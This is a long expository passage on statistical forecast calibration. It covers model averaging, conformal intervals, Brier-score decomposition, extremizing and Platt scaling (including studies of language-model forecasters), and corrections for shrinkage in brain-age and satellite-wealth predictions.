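Bayesian model averaging gives each model its own distribution and averages these distributions, with weights that reflect how well each model has predicted past data. Adrian Raftery and colleagues adapted it to weather ensembles in 2005. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the models' forecasts after bias correction, w₁, w₂ and so on are weights that add up to 1, and each distribution has the variance σ², the combined distribution has

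mean = Σ wᵢfᵢ and variance = Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − mean)² + σ².

The sum measures the disagreement between the models, and σ² is the variance of the error that remains even when they agree. If two equally weighted teachers predict 58 and 66 and σ² is 48, the combined forecast has a mean of 62 and a variance of 16 + 48 = 64.

The forecaster must estimate σ² for the combination. The two teachers in the earlier section on averaging use different information, and their errors each have a variance of 64. Their disagreement adds 9 on average, so averaging their two correct distributions gives a variance of 73. The average of their predictions has an MSE of 55, so the combined distribution is too wide, and σ² for the combination should be 46. When all the models share a fault, their disagreement instead understates the uncertainty, and the fitted σ² corrects for this only if the fault was equally large in the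 past data.

#### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction gives intervals with guaranteed coverage and needs no assumption about the shape of the errors. The simplest version has three steps.

1. Take n cases that the model did not see in training and calculate the absolute error of each prediction.
2. Sort these errors and find the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. Add this number to each new prediction, and subtract it, to get the interval.

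With 99 pupils and α = 0.1, the forecaster uses the 90th smallest error. The interval then contains a new pupil's mark with probability at least 1 − α and, if no two errors are equal, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The proof requires only that the new case and the n old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest. This guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but the intervals will be wider.

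The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of past pupils and over all new pupils. Actual coverage varies from one set of 99 past pupils to another, with a mean of 90 percent and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Because every pupil gets an interval of the same width, coverage can still be 99.9 percent for predictable pupils and 79 percent for the others. With fewer than 9 past pupils, no finite interval is wide enough to guarantee 90 percent coverage.

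Weather and economic data also change over time, so old and new cases are not exchangeable. Online conformal prediction adjusts the intervals as results come in. Asch and colleagues start from the ensemble's 5th and 95th percentiles and extend the interval at each end by a padding c, which can be negative. Each time the outcome of a forecast becomes known, they update the padding:

new c = old c + η × (miss − α),

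where miss is 1 if the outcome was outside the interval and 0 if not, and η is the step size. For 90 percent intervals, a miss raises c by 0.9η and a hit lowers it by 0.1η, so c stays level when there is one miss for every nine hits.

If both outcomes and ensemble percentiles stay within a range of width b, the padding stays bounded. For forecasts τ steps ahead, the miss rate over T forecasts differs from α by at most (b + τη)/(ηT). This holds for any sequence of outcomes, but the bound can be loose. With temperatures in a 40-degree range, a step size of 0.5 degrees and three years of daily forecasts five days ahead, it allows an error of almost 8 percentage points. In practice, the method came within 1 percentage point of the target within a few days. The continuous ranked probability score hardly changed, so the better coverage did not come from needlessly wide intervals.

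A correct long-run miss rate also doesn't guarantee that each day's interval is useful. Intervals that included every possible temperature on nine days out of ten and none on the tenth would have a miss rate of 10%.

The guarantee does not apply to extreme events. On days when the observed value was above the 95th percentile for the place and date, the original ensembles' coverage was always worse than their coverage across all days. The correction improved it for temperature but only slightly for rain. Part of this shortfall is unavoidable because the test selects days by their outcome. The school's calibrated forecaster has 90 percent intervals with exactly the correct coverage overall, but they cover only about half of the marks in the top 5 percent.

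Asch and colleagues calculate a separate padding for each place, variable and lead time, so the intervals' coverage rate doesn't apply to several days or places taken together. If errors on ten days were independent, ten separate 90 percent intervals would contain all ten outcomes only 35 percent of the time. Some methods produce regions that cover a whole path, but *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) notes that one of them, JANET, has not yet been evaluated on time series foundation models.

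## Probability forecasts that stay too close to the average

Many forecasts concern events that either happen or don't, such as a party winning an election. If we code an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0, the average outcome among cases with the same known information is the share of events that happen, so the conditional mean is a probability. This probability also determines the whole forecast distribution, because a 70 percent chance that something happens means a 30 percent chance that it doesn't. A forecaster who gets the point prediction right therefore also gets the uncertainty right.

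If a share b of all events happen (the base rate), the outcomes have a variance of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 when half the events happen and 0.09 when one in ten does. Even ideal probabilities vary less than this unless every one of them is 0 or 100 percent. Suppose a forecaster gives 500 questions a 70 percent chance of "yes" and another 500 a 30 percent chance, and exactly those shares turn out "yes", so half of all the answers are "yes". The probabilities then have a variance of 0.04, while the outcomes have a variance of 0.25.

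Grouping these forecasts by outcome makes them look too close to the average, as it does even with good forecasts. The average forecast was 58 percent for events that happened and 42 percent for those that didn't.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score, which Maraun used to test inflated forecasts, is the mean squared error of probabilities:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²,

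where p is the forecast probability and o is the outcome, 1 or 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, and someone who always gives the base rate scores b(1 − b).

To split the score, put all questions with the same forecast into one group. Group k contains a share wₖ of the questions, its forecast is pₖ, and a share fₖ of its events happen. The algebra that showed the conditional mean to be the best forecast gives the group's average score:

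(pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ).

The second term is the variance of the outcomes within the group. By the law of total variance, the average of these within-group variances is b(1 − b) minus the variance of the fₖ around b. Averaging over all groups therefore gives

Brier score = Σwₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σwₖ(fₖ − b)² + b(1 − b).

Forecasters call the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty, and the formula the Murphy decomposition, after Allan Murphy, who published it in 1973. Reliability is the squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so lower is better, and recalibration can remove it. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, which depends on the forecaster's information. Uncertainty depends only on the events. When forecasts take many different values, evaluators group similar ones, which makes the split approximate.

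The table compares three forecasters who each answer 1,000 questions with a base rate of 50 percent.

| | Calibrated | Underconfident | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 30% and 70% | 30% and 70% | 15% and 85% |
| Share of events that happen | 30% and 70% | 15% and 85% | 30% and 70% |
| Variance of forecasts | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.1225 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Resolution | 0.04 | 0.1225 | 0.04 |
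| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.2325 |

The calibrated and underconfident forecasters state identical probabilities, so nobody could tell which is which from the forecasts alone. The calibrated forecaster needs new information to improve, but the underconfident one could use what it already knows to cut its score from 0.15 to 0.1275 by saying 15 and 85 percent. Even without that change, the underconfident forecaster has the better score, because its extra information outweighs its miscalibration.

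A reliability diagram plots the share of events that happen in each group against the stated probability. The calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. The underconfident forecaster's points lie on a steeper line, with a slope of 1.75, and the overconfident forecaster's on a flatter one, with a slope of 0.57. These are the recalibration slopes from earlier sections. Small groups can mislead, since the observed share among 20 events that each have a 70 percent chance has a standard error of 10 percentage points.

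Many studies summarize the diagram with the expected calibration error, the average absolute gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. This error is 0.15 for both the underconfident and the overconfident forecaster, so it doesn't show which way to correct their forecasts.

### Why averages of good forecasts are too moderate

Averaging the predictions of two teachers with different information pulled them too close to the mean, and probabilities behave the same way. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, state that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is necessarily uncalibrated. For a simple average of two forecasts, p and q, a short calculation shows the direction of the error. Each forecast is calibrated, so its covariance with the outcome equals its own variance. The covariance of the average with the outcome is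 therefore [Var(p) + Var(q)]/2. But the variance of the average is

[Var(p) + Var(q)]/2 − Var(p − q)/4,

which is smaller whenever the two forecasters sometimes disagree. The recalibration slope, the covariance divided by the variance, is then above 1.

Suppose half of all events happen, and two analysts have independent clues about each one. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 70 percent means odds of 7 to 3. If each clue alone would justify 70 percent, each multiplies the odds by 7/3. Together they give odds of 49 to 9, or 84 percent, but the average of the two forecasts is still 70 percent. Across all events, the Brier score is 0.21 for one analyst, 0.193 for the average of the two, and 0.181 for the correct combination.

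If both analysts read the same report, there is only one clue, and 70 percent is the right combined forecast. *Forecast Combinations*, a 2022 review, concludes from this that seeking diverse forecasts can improve a combined point prediction but worsen a combined probability forecast.

Random error also pulls the average of several forecasts toward 50 percent. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that near either end of the probability scale, errors have more room toward the middle than toward the end. Suppose the evidence justifies 95 percent and three forecasters say 81, 95 and 99 percent. Their average is 92 percent, but their median is 95. Baron and colleagues note that the median doesn't have this problem.

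### Extremizing and Platt scaling

Extremizing moves a probability away from the middle:

new p = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ].

The formula raises the odds to the power a. With a = 2.5, a forecast of 70 percent becomes 89 percent, 30 percent becomes 11 percent, and 50 percent stays the same. For the two analysts with independent clues, the right value of a is exactly 2, because squaring odds of 7 to 3 gives 49 to 9. For n analysts, it would be n if their clues were all independent and 1 if they all had the same clue. For real groups, it is usually somewhere between.

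Platt scaling estimates the correction from past questions. Let L = ln[p/(1 − p)] be the log-odds of a forecast. The corrected probability is

new p = 1 / [1 + e^−(aL + c)],

and a logistic regression of outcomes on L gives a and c. The number a is a recalibration slope on the log-odds scale, above 1 for underconfident forecasts, and c shifts all of them up or down. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, show that extremizing is Platt scaling with c = 0. Unlike a recalibration line, Platt scaling never gives a probability below 0 or above 1. It also keeps the order of the forecasts as long as a is positive.

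The extremizing formula pushes forecasts away from 50 percent, which is right only if the base rate is 50 percent. Suppose one event in ten happens and two analysts with independent clues each say 20 percent. Each clue raises the odds from 1/9 to 1/4, so both together justify 36 percent. Extremizing with a = 2 instead lowers the forecast to 6 percent. Satopää and Ungar (2015) therefore push averages away from the overall mean. A forecaster can do this by multiplying the average forecast's distance from the base rate by a on the log-odds scale.

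### Tournaments and prediction markets

Much of the evidence for extremizing comes from tournaments in which many people give probabilities for geopolitical events. In 2014 Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported that extremizing improved average forecasts of international events. The same year, Ville Satopää and colleagues found that the best factor for multiplying the average log-odds was between about 1.2 and 3.9 for a set of geopolitical questions. The whole range is above 1, so there is little doubt that those crowds were underconfident. But it is too wide for other forecasters to choose a factor from it, since a factor of 1.2 turns 70 percent into 73 percent and a factor of 3.9 turns it into 96 percent.

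Even the best forecasters seem to gain from this correction. Alur and colleagues studied superforecasters, people with outstanding records in such tournaments, who had answered 498 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a public question set. They took the median forecast of about eight superforecasters per question and found that the best factor for these medians was 1.72. They chose that factor using the same questions they scored it on, which overstates the gain. Random error doesn't compress a median in the way Baron and colleagues describe, so the gain more likely comes from differences in the forecasters' information.

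Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, can also be underconfident. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket using the log-odds slope from Platt scaling. Prices for political events were persistently too close to 50 percent on both exchanges. On Kalshi, prices were even more compressed in larger political trades, but this result was not robust on Polymarket. About half of the raw variation in slopes between groups of contracts was estimation noise, so correcting each group by its own measured slope would often mean correcting noise.

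### When extremizing does harm

If the two analysts read the same report, extremizing their 70 percent forecast to 84 percent worsens the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.231. Forecasters share much of their information when they can see each other's forecasts or follow the same news. *Aggregating Forecasts*, a set of course slides, advises people who read several briefings to check whether each author brings a different perspective before becoming more confident than any single author.

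Extremizing can make an average forecast worse when the individual forecasters are overconfident. Suppose several forecasters all say 85 percent for events that happen 70 percent of the time. Their average is 85 percent, and extremizing it with a factor of 1.73 gives 95 percent. The Brier score rises from 0.2325 to 0.274, which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 percent. These forecasts need a factor of about 0.5, which turns 85 percent into 70. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) calls this anti-extremizing and examines when to use it instead of extremizing.

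With few resolved questions, extremizing can appear to improve forecasts that were already right. Extremizing a forecast from 70 to 89 percent lowers the average Brier score only if such events happen more than 79.5 percent of the time, halfway between the two numbers. If the true rate is 70 percent, at least 16 of 20 independent events will still happen in nearly one sample out of four, and extremizing will look like an improvement. With 200 independent questions, it would look like an improvement in about one sample out of 1,100.

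Related questions provide less evidence of forecasting skill than the same number of independent ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hidden coin toss that decides whether every later toss in a series has a two-thirds chance of heads or of tails. Before the hidden toss, the right forecast for each later toss is 50 percent. Once the hidden coin has landed, though, someone who committed in advance to the side it favors has the best expected score, and will very probably win if the series is long. Similarly, when a hundred questions all depend on one election, a bold forecaster can beat a calibrated one without knowing anything more.

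### Do language models hedge?

Researchers disagree about whether language models' probabilities stay too close to 50 percent. Alur and colleagues believe they do, and suggest that models often give 60 percent when they should give 85. They suspect that training on human feedback causes this caution, which they call hedging, the word Maraun used for exaggeration. Their system runs ten copies of a language model, mainly OpenAI's o3, which search the news separately and each give a probability. Another agent looks into the disagreements, and Platt scaling adjusts the final number.

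One of their examples clearly shows hedging. Asked whether a 14-year-old swimming record would stand for another month, o3 lowered its forecast from 98 to 97 percent explicitly "to hedge". The other example is weak. The model gave a 60 percent chance that an index of corporate bonds would rise within a month, and the index rose. But the model put the historical rate at about 61 percent, so 60 may have been a good forecast, even though any forecast below 100 percent looks too low when judged only by the outcome.

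Their test of Platt scaling is better evidence. On the 498 ForecastBench questions, the average of ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140. Scaling it with a factor of √3, which earlier theoretical work had proposed, lowered the score to 0.1076. Extremizing the average log-odds by the same factor gave 0.1085. Corrections fitted to a different set of questions lowered the score less, to 0.1104 for Platt scaling and 0.1134 for isotonic regression.

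The complete system also scored 0.1076, and the unscaled superforecasters scored 0.1110, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Alur and colleagues argue that a fair comparison must scale both sets of forecasts. Their system still scored better when they gave the superforecasters the scaling factor that produced their best score.

Averages of ten noisy forecasts tend to be too moderate even if no individual forecast is, so the gain from scaling doesn't prove that a single model's forecasts are too moderate.

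Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) later found the opposite in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, when they applied the same factor of √3 to forecasts from GPT-5.1 with news search. On 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026, the Brier score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Averaging ten runs improved it to 0.1417, so random differences between runs seem to have hurt this forecaster's accuracy more than any hedging did.

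The benefit of Platt scaling also depends on the model. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kevin Murphy (2026) reports small gains for Kimi K2.5 and no statistically clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Kimi, Platt scaling with a separate shift for each source gained slightly more than the ordinary version.

#### Findings of overconfidence

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, asked five models 300 questions from Kalshi and found all of them overconfident. Only Claude Opus 4.5 beat the base rate, with a Brier score of 0.227 against 0.24. Of the 20 events it gave probabilities above 90 percent, 14 happened, and of the 36 it gave probabilities below 10 percent, 7 happened. Both errors are toward overconfidence, although the groups are small.

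The worst result, GPT-5.2's Brier score of 0.433, should be interpreted with caution. It is much worse than always saying 50 percent, but only one of the model's 300 forecasts was below 50 percent, even though 60 percent of the events didn't happen. The instructions asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of "yes". The model probably gave its confidence in its own answer instead, so a confident "no" counted as a forecast that the event would happen. This doesn't explain all the overconfidence, because across the five models, answers given with more than 90 percent confidence were wrong 15 to 32 percent of the time.

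DeepSeek's model was more obviously overconfident. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested forecasts of whether cancer trials would be completed, and DeepSeek answered exactly 0 or 100 percent for 85 percent of the trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the base rate's 0.193, until Platt scaling lowered it to 0.148. The log-odds of 0 and 100 percent are infinite, so anyone applying the formula must first move such answers slightly inward. All the models in the study also predicted too few completions, with average forecasts of 66 to 71 percent when 75 percent of trials were completed. The shift c in Platt scaling addresses this kind of error, but extremizing doesn't.

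How researchers obtain the probability may explain part of the disagreement. They can ask the model to state a number, or let it reason and then measure the probability it assigns to answering "Yes". *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) explains that reasoning before the answer often strengthens the model's preference for one side and pushes the probability of "Yes" toward 0 or 1. The paper also reports that a separate calibrator trained on outcomes and human forecasts did better than Platt scaling and isotonic regression.

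The table shows what the corrections did. The studies used different questions, so only the scores within a row are comparable.

| Forecasts | Correction | Brier score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues, average of ten runs | Platt scaling, factor √3 | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.1 | Platt scaling, factor √3 | 0.152 | 0.154 |
| *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, DeepSeek | Platt scaling | 0.223 | 0.148 |
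| *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Claude Sonnet 4 | Trained calibrator | 0.146 | 0.125 |

Other studies did not find that forecasts were generally too close to the average or too far from it. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), the average football forecasts of seven model versions broadly matched the observed frequencies, with no consistent bias. All the models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) were better calibrated than the market prices for the same events.

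#### How much recalibration can gain

Recalibrating probabilities can lower a Brier score by at most the reliability term in its Murphy decomposition. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 questions from Polymarket without letting them search for news. On questions resolved after June 2025, Claude Opus had a Brier score of 0.193, with a reliability of 0.012, a resolution of 0.034 and an uncertainty of 0.215. Perfect recalibration would lower the score only to about 0.181. Most of the remaining error comes from missing information, and a good forecaster without that information should give probabilities near the base rate.

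The four Claude models in the study also made similar mistakes. The correlation between their squared errors averaged 0.75 on these questions, compared with 0.53 on questions resolved before 2025, whose outcomes could have been in the training data. Li and colleagues conclude that the models converge on the same hedged predictions. Four forecasts that agree this closely provide little independent evidence, so their agreement is a poor reason to extremize.

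Miscalibration can be much larger on other tasks. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fitted Platt scaling to each model and domain. This improved the Brier scores of four models without special training for the task by 0.077 to 0.102, and those of three trained models by at most 0.007. The models' ability to rank likely cases above unlikely ones hardly changed.

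Better use of information can improve both calibration and ranking. Yuan and colleagues trained a small language model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts after reading its forecasts and reasoning on groups of related questions, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1 percent and by at least 5 percent. The revisions lowered the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1375. When they removed the reasoning and left only the questions and probabilities, the score was 0.1476, so most of the gain came from the evidence in the reasoning.

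## Predictions used as data in later analyses

Researchers often use predictions in place of outcomes they can't afford to measure. An economist might have wealth surveys for a few villages and satellite-based predictions for the rest, and use the predictions to compare villages that received aid with villages that didn't. Expected shrinkage can make the estimated difference between the two groups too small, even though it isn't a flaw in a forecast of one village's wealth.

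### How much an effect shrinks

Regress the predictions on the outcomes and write the result as

ŷ = a + k × y + u,

where k is the outcome slope and u is the part of the prediction that the outcome doesn't explain. Let w be some other variable, such as the district a pupil lives in, and suppose that w has no correlation with u. The constant a and the remainder u then add nothing to the covariance, so Cov(ŷ, w) = k × Cov(y, w). Dividing both sides by Var(w) turns the covariances into regression slopes:

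effect of w on the predictions = k × effect of w on the outcomes.

For least squares, k equals R², which is 0.36 in the school example, so a true difference of 5 marks between two districts shrinks to 1.8 marks in the predictions.

Restoring the variance doesn't solve this. Inflated predictions would differ by 3 marks between the districts. Unless the model that makes the draws includes district as a predictor, random draws would still differ by 1.8, because the noise averages zero in both districts. Dividing by the outcome slope recovers the 5 marks, but only if w is uncorrelated with u, which here means that pupils with the same mark get the same average prediction in both districts.

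If instead one district has better coursework, and pupils with the same coursework get the same average mark in both districts, the predictions differ by the full 5 marks. If one district serves breakfast on exam day and this adds 5 marks, the predictions don't differ at all, because the pupils have already handed in their coursework.

| True difference of 5 marks, and | Difference in predictions | After dividing by 0.36 |
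|---|---|---|
| Same mark means same average prediction | 1.8 | 5 |
| Same coursework means same average mark | 5 | 13.9 |
| Difference arises after the coursework | 0 | 0 |

The first row is most plausible when the outcome causes the predictors. For example, age changes the brain, and wealth changes how a village looks from above.

Dividing also increases the random error. With 100 pupils from each district, the difference of 1.8 has a standard error of 0.85. After the correction, the difference is 5 and the standard error is 2.4, so the evidence that the districts differ is as strong as before. With real marks, the standard error would be 1.4. To match that precision, the researcher would need predictions for about 2.8 times as many pupils (1/0.36).

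### Two corrections for brain age

Neuroscientists train models to predict a healthy person's age from a brain scan. They calculate the brain-age gap, the predicted age minus the true age, and treat a large gap as a sign that the brain has aged early. They already know the outcome, age, and want the part of the prediction that it doesn't explain.

Shrinkage makes the gap between predicted and actual age depend on age. *Pitfalls in brain age analyses* (Butler, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a model learns nothing from the scans and predicts the average age, 10, for everyone. All 15-year-olds then have a gap of −5 and all 5-year-olds a gap of +5, so any difference in gap between two groups reflects only a difference in their ages.

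The preprint of that paper, *Statistical Pitfalls in Brain Age Analyses*, shows the same problem in real data. The researchers trained a model on 317 people aged 8 to 22 with no history of mental illness and applied it to 862 who had one. The gap's correlation with scores on tests of complex thinking was −0.30. Older participants do better on these tests and tend to have lower gaps. After the researchers removed the effect of age from the gap, the correlation was −0.01.

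Researchers use two main corrections. Both start with a regression of predicted age on true age, which gives a slope k and an intercept m. The first correction divides by the slope:

corrected age = (predicted age − m)/k.

The second adds the true age and subtracts the fitted line:

corrected age = predicted age + true age − (k × true age + m).

Predicted age is k × true age + m + u, where u is the remainder, so the first correction gives the true age plus u/k, and the second gives the true age plus u. After either correction, the average error no longer depends on age. But the second correction uses the person's true age, which is the quantity the model is meant to predict.

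#### Why the second correction flatters a model

The table applies both corrections to least-squares predictions of an outcome with a variance of 100, like the school's marks.

| Correlation, r | MSE, uncorrected | MSE after dividing | MSE after adding the true value | Correlation after adding the true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19 | 23 | 15 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 178 | 23 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 91 | 1,011 | 8 | 0.96 |
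| 0 | 100 | Impossible | 0 | 1.00 |

With the second correction, the model with a correlation of 0.3 appears to beat the one with 0.6. The model that has learned nothing looks perfect, because its predictions are constant, so u is zero and the "corrected age" equals the true age.

For least-squares predictions, the correlation after the second correction is

1/√[1 + r²(1 − r²)],

if the researchers estimate k and m from the same people they correct. This formula is lowest when r² is 0.5, where it gives 0.89. A least-squares model therefore can't get a corrected correlation below 0.89, however poor it is. Butler and colleagues list published examples of the effect. In one study, the correlation between true and predicted age rose from 0.06 to 0.99, and in another R² rose from 0.38 to 0.88.

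The practice continues in *Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features* by Kabenova, Zhulduzbayev and colleagues (2026). They predicted the ages of 179 healthy people in Kazakhstan aged 7 to 20, applied the second correction, and reported that performance improved. The mean absolute error fell from 1.55 to 1.41 years, R² rose from 0.76 to 0.81, and the correlation rose from 0.87 to 0.92.

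All of that improvement comes from the correction formula, with no new information from the scans. The ages had a standard deviation of 4.03 years, the outcome slope was 0.77 and the uncorrected correlation was 0.87, which together imply that u has a standard deviation of 1.76 years. The correlation of true age plus u with true age is then 0.92, and R² is 0.81, as reported. If Kabenova and colleagues had divided by the slope instead, every error would have been u/0.77, and the mean absolute error would have been 1.83 years. The uncorrected mean absolute error of 1.55 years, which they also report, is the one that describes how well the model predicts age.

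de Lange, Anatürk and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the gap*, tested the effect by damaging their own models. They used brain scans of about 37,000 people from UK Biobank, a British health database, and 622 from a Cambridge study, and randomly reassigned the ages of up to 75 percent of the participants. The corrected figures indicated high accuracy even for models that performed poorly before the correction. They recommend inspecting the uncorrected results, which show how much the predictions vary. They also found that the usual measures depend on the age range of the sample, so an error of 1.5 years among children can't be compared with an error of 2.5 years among adults.

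Dividing by the slope raises the error. *White matter brain age as a biomarker of cerebrovascular burden* (Du, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applied this correction to 11,168 people in UK Biobank. The correlation between the gap and age went from −0.54 to 0.04, and the mean absolute error rose from 2.57 to 2.84 years. The predictions had a correlation of 0.902 with age, so R² was 0.81. In theory, dividing by R² multiplies a typical error by √(1/0.81), or 1.11, which would raise the error from 2.57 to 2.85 years, close to the observed 2.84.

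#### Which correction to use

The second correction is sound if researchers use the result only as a gap. The corrected gap is u, the part of the prediction that age doesn't explain, and comparing it between patients and healthy people is a reasonable test. Mueller, Starck and colleagues (2026), in *Local and global patterns support medical imaging as a biomarker of ageing*, used it this way on 70,000 scans of the brain and other organs, and linked larger gaps to diseases such as multiple sclerosis. Researchers can also leave the gap uncorrected and include age as a variable in the later analysis. *A Nonlinear Simulation Framework Supports Adjusting for Age When Analyzing BrainAGE* recommends this unless the groups have matching ages, the age range is narrow, or the variable of interest is unrelated to age.

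The corrections give different effect sizes. Suppose a disease changes the brain as much as 5 extra years of life would. With an outcome slope of 0.77, predicted age rises by 3.85 years. The second correction leaves this at 3.85, while dividing by the slope gives 5. Dividing is therefore better for stating an effect in years, provided the disease affects the scan as ageing does. Statistical significance is the same either way, because dividing scales the effect and its standard error by the same factor. Some current work divides by the slope, including the 2026 study *Regional brain aging signatures predict mortality through neurovascular immune mechanisms*.

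The slope and intercept also have to fit the people whose predicted ages researchers correct. *MRI‐informed cortical features for brain age prediction in age‐specific adulthoods* reports an age correction for people aged 18 to 38, whose uncorrected predictions had an R² of 0.16. With coefficients from the training data, which didn't fit the new group, R² fell to −0.35, worse than predicting the average age for everyone. With coefficients from the test data, R² rose to 0.77, but that figure is inflated because the correction used the test participants' true ages.

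### Outcome-calibrated regression

Lee and Chen apply the first correction during fitting. Their outcome-calibrated regression minimizes squared error while requiring an outcome slope of exactly 1 and the right average.

A short derivation shows what this costs. An outcome slope of 1 means that Cov(y, ŷ) = Var(y). Putting that into the usual formula for the MSE gives

MSE = Var(y) + Var(ŷ) − 2 × Var(y) = Var(ŷ) − Var(y).

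The best such predictions are therefore the ones that vary least. Their standard deviation must be SD(y)/r for the slope to be 1, so they also need the highest possible correlation with the outcome, which for a linear model is that of the least-squares predictions. The solution is to take the least-squares predictions and divide their distances from the mean by R². Their variance is Var(y)/R², and so

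MSE = Var(y)/R² − Var(y) = (1 − R²) × Var(y)/R².

This is the ordinary MSE divided by R², which for the school is 64/0.36, the 178 mentioned earlier. When R² is below 0.5, it is larger than the MSE from predicting the mean for everybody.

Lee and Chen's first simulation agrees with the formula. The table shows their results for 500 cases, averaged over 500 repetitions.

| Predictors | SD of noise | Ordinary MSE | Outcome slope | Ordinary MSE ÷ slope | MSE of outcome-calibrated regression |
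|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.246 | 0.835 | 0.295 | 0.295 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.248 | 0.669 | 0.371 | 0.372 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.992 | 0.558 | 1.778 | 1.787 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.994 | 0.335 | 2.967 | 3.011 |

In the last row the outcomes have a variance of 1.5, so the calibrated predictions have twice the MSE of a constant.

These predictions are meant for comparing groups and can badly mislead when read individually. For example, a pupil whose ordinary prediction is 62 gets a stretched prediction of 83, although such pupils average 62. Lee and Chen also derive prediction intervals for new cases, centred on the stretched predictions. To justify the intervals, they treat the calibration constraints as fixed and assume that the true coefficients satisfy them, which is true only if the outcomes contain no noise.

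#### A simulation with uninformative predictors

Lee and Chen's second simulation was meant to show that the method recovers an effect that ordinary regression shrinks. They generated outcomes and a variable w with a true effect of 0.5, fitted both kinds of regression, and regressed the predictions on w. The ordinary estimates were between 0.002 and 0.013, but they should have been about 0.17 to 0.42 (0.5 × R²) if the predictors had been as informative as in the first simulation.

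Predictors unrelated to the outcome would produce estimates that small. With such predictors, least squares fits only chance patterns, and p predictors reproduce on average a share p/n of any variation among n cases. The expected estimate is therefore 0.5 × p/n, which matches the results in every row. In each of the last two columns, the first figure is for the outcome with less noise and the second is for the outcome with more.

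| Cases, n | Predictors, p | 0.5 × p/n | Average ordinary estimate | SD of corrected estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.005 and 0.004 | 2.2 and 3.3 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.002 and 0.002 | 1.6 and 3.1 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.0125 | 0.012 and 0.013 | 0.6 and 0.8 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.005 and 0.005 | 0.6 and 0.8 |

The simulation therefore tests what happens when a researcher divides by a slope that is almost zero. The corrected estimates are about right on average, with means between 0.26 and 0.66, but when their standard deviation is 3.3, a single study could easily produce an estimate of −3 or +4 when the true effect is 0.5. The 95 percent intervals contain the true value at least 95 percent of the time only because they are extremely wide. The proof that effects shrink by R² still holds, and so does the correction if its assumption is met, but the simulation gives no evidence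 about how well the method works with useful predictors.

An earlier version of the idea also covers nonlinear models. Lee and Chen (2024), in *A Systematic Bias of Machine Learning Regression Models and Its Correction*, split the training cases into those above and those below the average outcome, and forced the mean prediction in each group to equal the group's mean outcome. They added this constraint to the lasso and to kernel ridge regression, a penalised method that can fit curves. In three simulated problems, the outcome slope on new cases rose from 0.44–0.67 to 0.88–0.97. The typical error also rose in all six comparisons, by 9 to 41 percent.

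### Wealth maps from satellite images

In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) want one team to produce a map of predicted wealth that many others can use, which they call "one map, many trials". The wealth data come from household surveys of about 69,000 clusters in Africa. Each cluster has 20 to 30 households and a score from 0 to 100 based on what the households own. A neural network learned to predict the score from satellite images. On new clusters it had an R² of about 0.75 and an average outcome slope of 0.79, so a true effect of 10 points could appear as 7.9.

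The linear correction is the same as the first of the two brain-age corrections. The map's makers estimate the slope and intercept on survey data they didn't use for training, then subtract the intercept from each prediction and divide by the slope. The map's users don't need survey data of their own.

#### Tweedie's formula

The other correction uses Tweedie's formula, which the statistician Herbert Robbins described in 1956. Suppose a measurement z is the sum of a true value θ and bell-shaped noise with variance σ². The average true value behind a given measurement is

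E[θ|z] = z + σ² × (slope of log p at z),

where p is the density of all the measurements, the curve that shows how common each value is. The slope of log p is positive where the curve rises and negative where it falls, so the formula moves each measurement toward more common values. It follows from differentiating p, which is an average of bell curves centred on the possible true values. Differentiating each curve multiplies it by (θ − z)/σ², so the slope of log p is the average of (θ − z)/σ² among cases with measurement z.

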